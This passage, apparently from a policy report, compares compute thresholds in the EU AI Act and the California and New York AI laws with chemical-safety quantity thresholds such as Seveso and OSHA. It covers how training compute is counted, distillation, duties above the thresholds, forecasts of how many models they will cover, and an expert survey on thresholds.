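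The AI laws are easier to update than the chemical rules, at least on paper. The EU's AI Act instructs the Commission to change the Act's threshold when technology requires it, a power that the Commission sought for the Seveso list in 2010 and did not get. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, though the Legislature would have to act on the advice. New York's office must recommend any changes in a yearly report from 2028. OSHA and EPA have no such schedule, and their main thresholds have hardly changed since the 1990s.

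### What counts toward the total

Developers usually continue to train a model after the main run, called pre-training. Fine-tuning uses selected examples, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for good answers. California and New York count the computing used for both toward their thresholds. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also counts computing used to generate artificial training data.

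Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They found that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to total training compute, and at most about 14% apart from one small robotics model, and that downstream companies fine-tune the same model many times. This argument was reasonable for 2024 models, but it depends on training after pre-training staying small. If a developer used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, counting only pre-training would miss half of the total.

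The harder cases involve more than one company. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and releases it, and another adds 2 × 10^25, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26. The California and New York laws define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than the threshold amount for the model, so neither company appears to be covered. Neighboring firms that each hold part of a stock can fall outside the Seveso rules in the same way.

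Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, has no chemical equivalent. Moving chlorine from a large tank to a small one leaves the total unchanged, but a distilled model can acquire abilities similar to the large model's with far less compute. New York's 2025 bill covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million. The 2026 amendment dropped the clause, and California never had one.

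Splitting a training run among several data centers does not reduce the compute counted toward the threshold, because the laws count operations per model, wherever the chips are. This is stricter than OSHA's rule, which counts widely separated stocks separately. The total may be harder to check, however, because each data center's operator sees only its own share of the work.

None of the four laws adds different models together as the Seveso summation rule adds different substances. A company that trained ten models with 9 × 10^25 operations each would be below the American thresholds, although its total would be nine times the limit.

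### Duties above the threshold and risks below it

The Seveso Directives impose heavier duties at larger quantities, whereas California and New York impose them on AI developers with higher revenue. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic information about the model and report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and report their assessments of catastrophic risk.

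Most commenters on OSHA's standard opposed exempting small businesses, and their objection applies to AI too, since a small company's model could be just as dangerous as a large one's. California's lawmakers seem to have accepted this drawback, acknowledging that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that this might require new legislation.

The EU, by contrast, gives all providers of general-purpose models some duties, such as documentation. Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations must also notify the Commission within two weeks, test their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A provider can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used. OSHA refused to let employers use their hazard analyses in this way.

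The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold for the heavier duties, after considering its size, training data, abilities and number of users. This resembles the general duty clause in American chemical law, except that the clause applies to any quantity without prior designation. California only encourages developers to report incidents with models below its threshold. The main protection for those models is ordinary law, such as liability for harm, and rules on particular uses of AI.

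### How many models the thresholds cover

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of released models above each threshold. They assumed compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that 30% to 40% of it would go into training released models. They divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts of the running total, with 90% ranges in brackets.

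| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning's method produced ranges that included every actual count for 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because they fitted the method to data from those years. Their database also leaves out less prominent models, so the medians are probably too low. On the other hand, some models in the count would not be subject to the EU's act because they are available only in other countries. Such estimates can be far off. EPA's 1996 forecast was more than four times the number of risk management plans that were filed.

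These totals are far smaller than the number of Seveso establishments, roughly 11,000, so a regulator could examine every model individually. But the number of sites in EPA's program has fallen since 1999, while the number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows by a larger amount each year.

Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold set relative to the largest model to date. A threshold at one-tenth of that model's training compute would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. This would keep the regulator's workload steady, but it would exempt a model because someone else had trained a much larger one. The chemical rules do not exempt a chlorine tank because a neighbor has built a larger one. A moving threshold makes sense only if a model is dangerous because it is ahead of what society has learned to handle.

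### What experts think

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts in September and October 2024 to rate their agreement with 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Compute thresholds should not be used alone to decide whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Developers above a compute threshold should assess risks further | 0.97 |
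| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need closer scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should be defined by training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

Of all the statements, the experts disagreed most about whether to have compute thresholds at all. Those from private companies were slightly against using them to identify systems for scrutiny (−0.17), while the others were in favor (0.79). Companies would bear the cost of the extra scrutiny, which may explain part of the gap.

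Experts in the survey tended to agree that thresholds from other industries might not suit advanced AI (0.82), but also that existing thresholds in safety-critical industries could help to set those for AI (0.61). Both statements concerned risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm, as in nuclear power and aviation. A threshold quantity does not specify a probability of harm, so these doubts apply less directly to chemical inventories.
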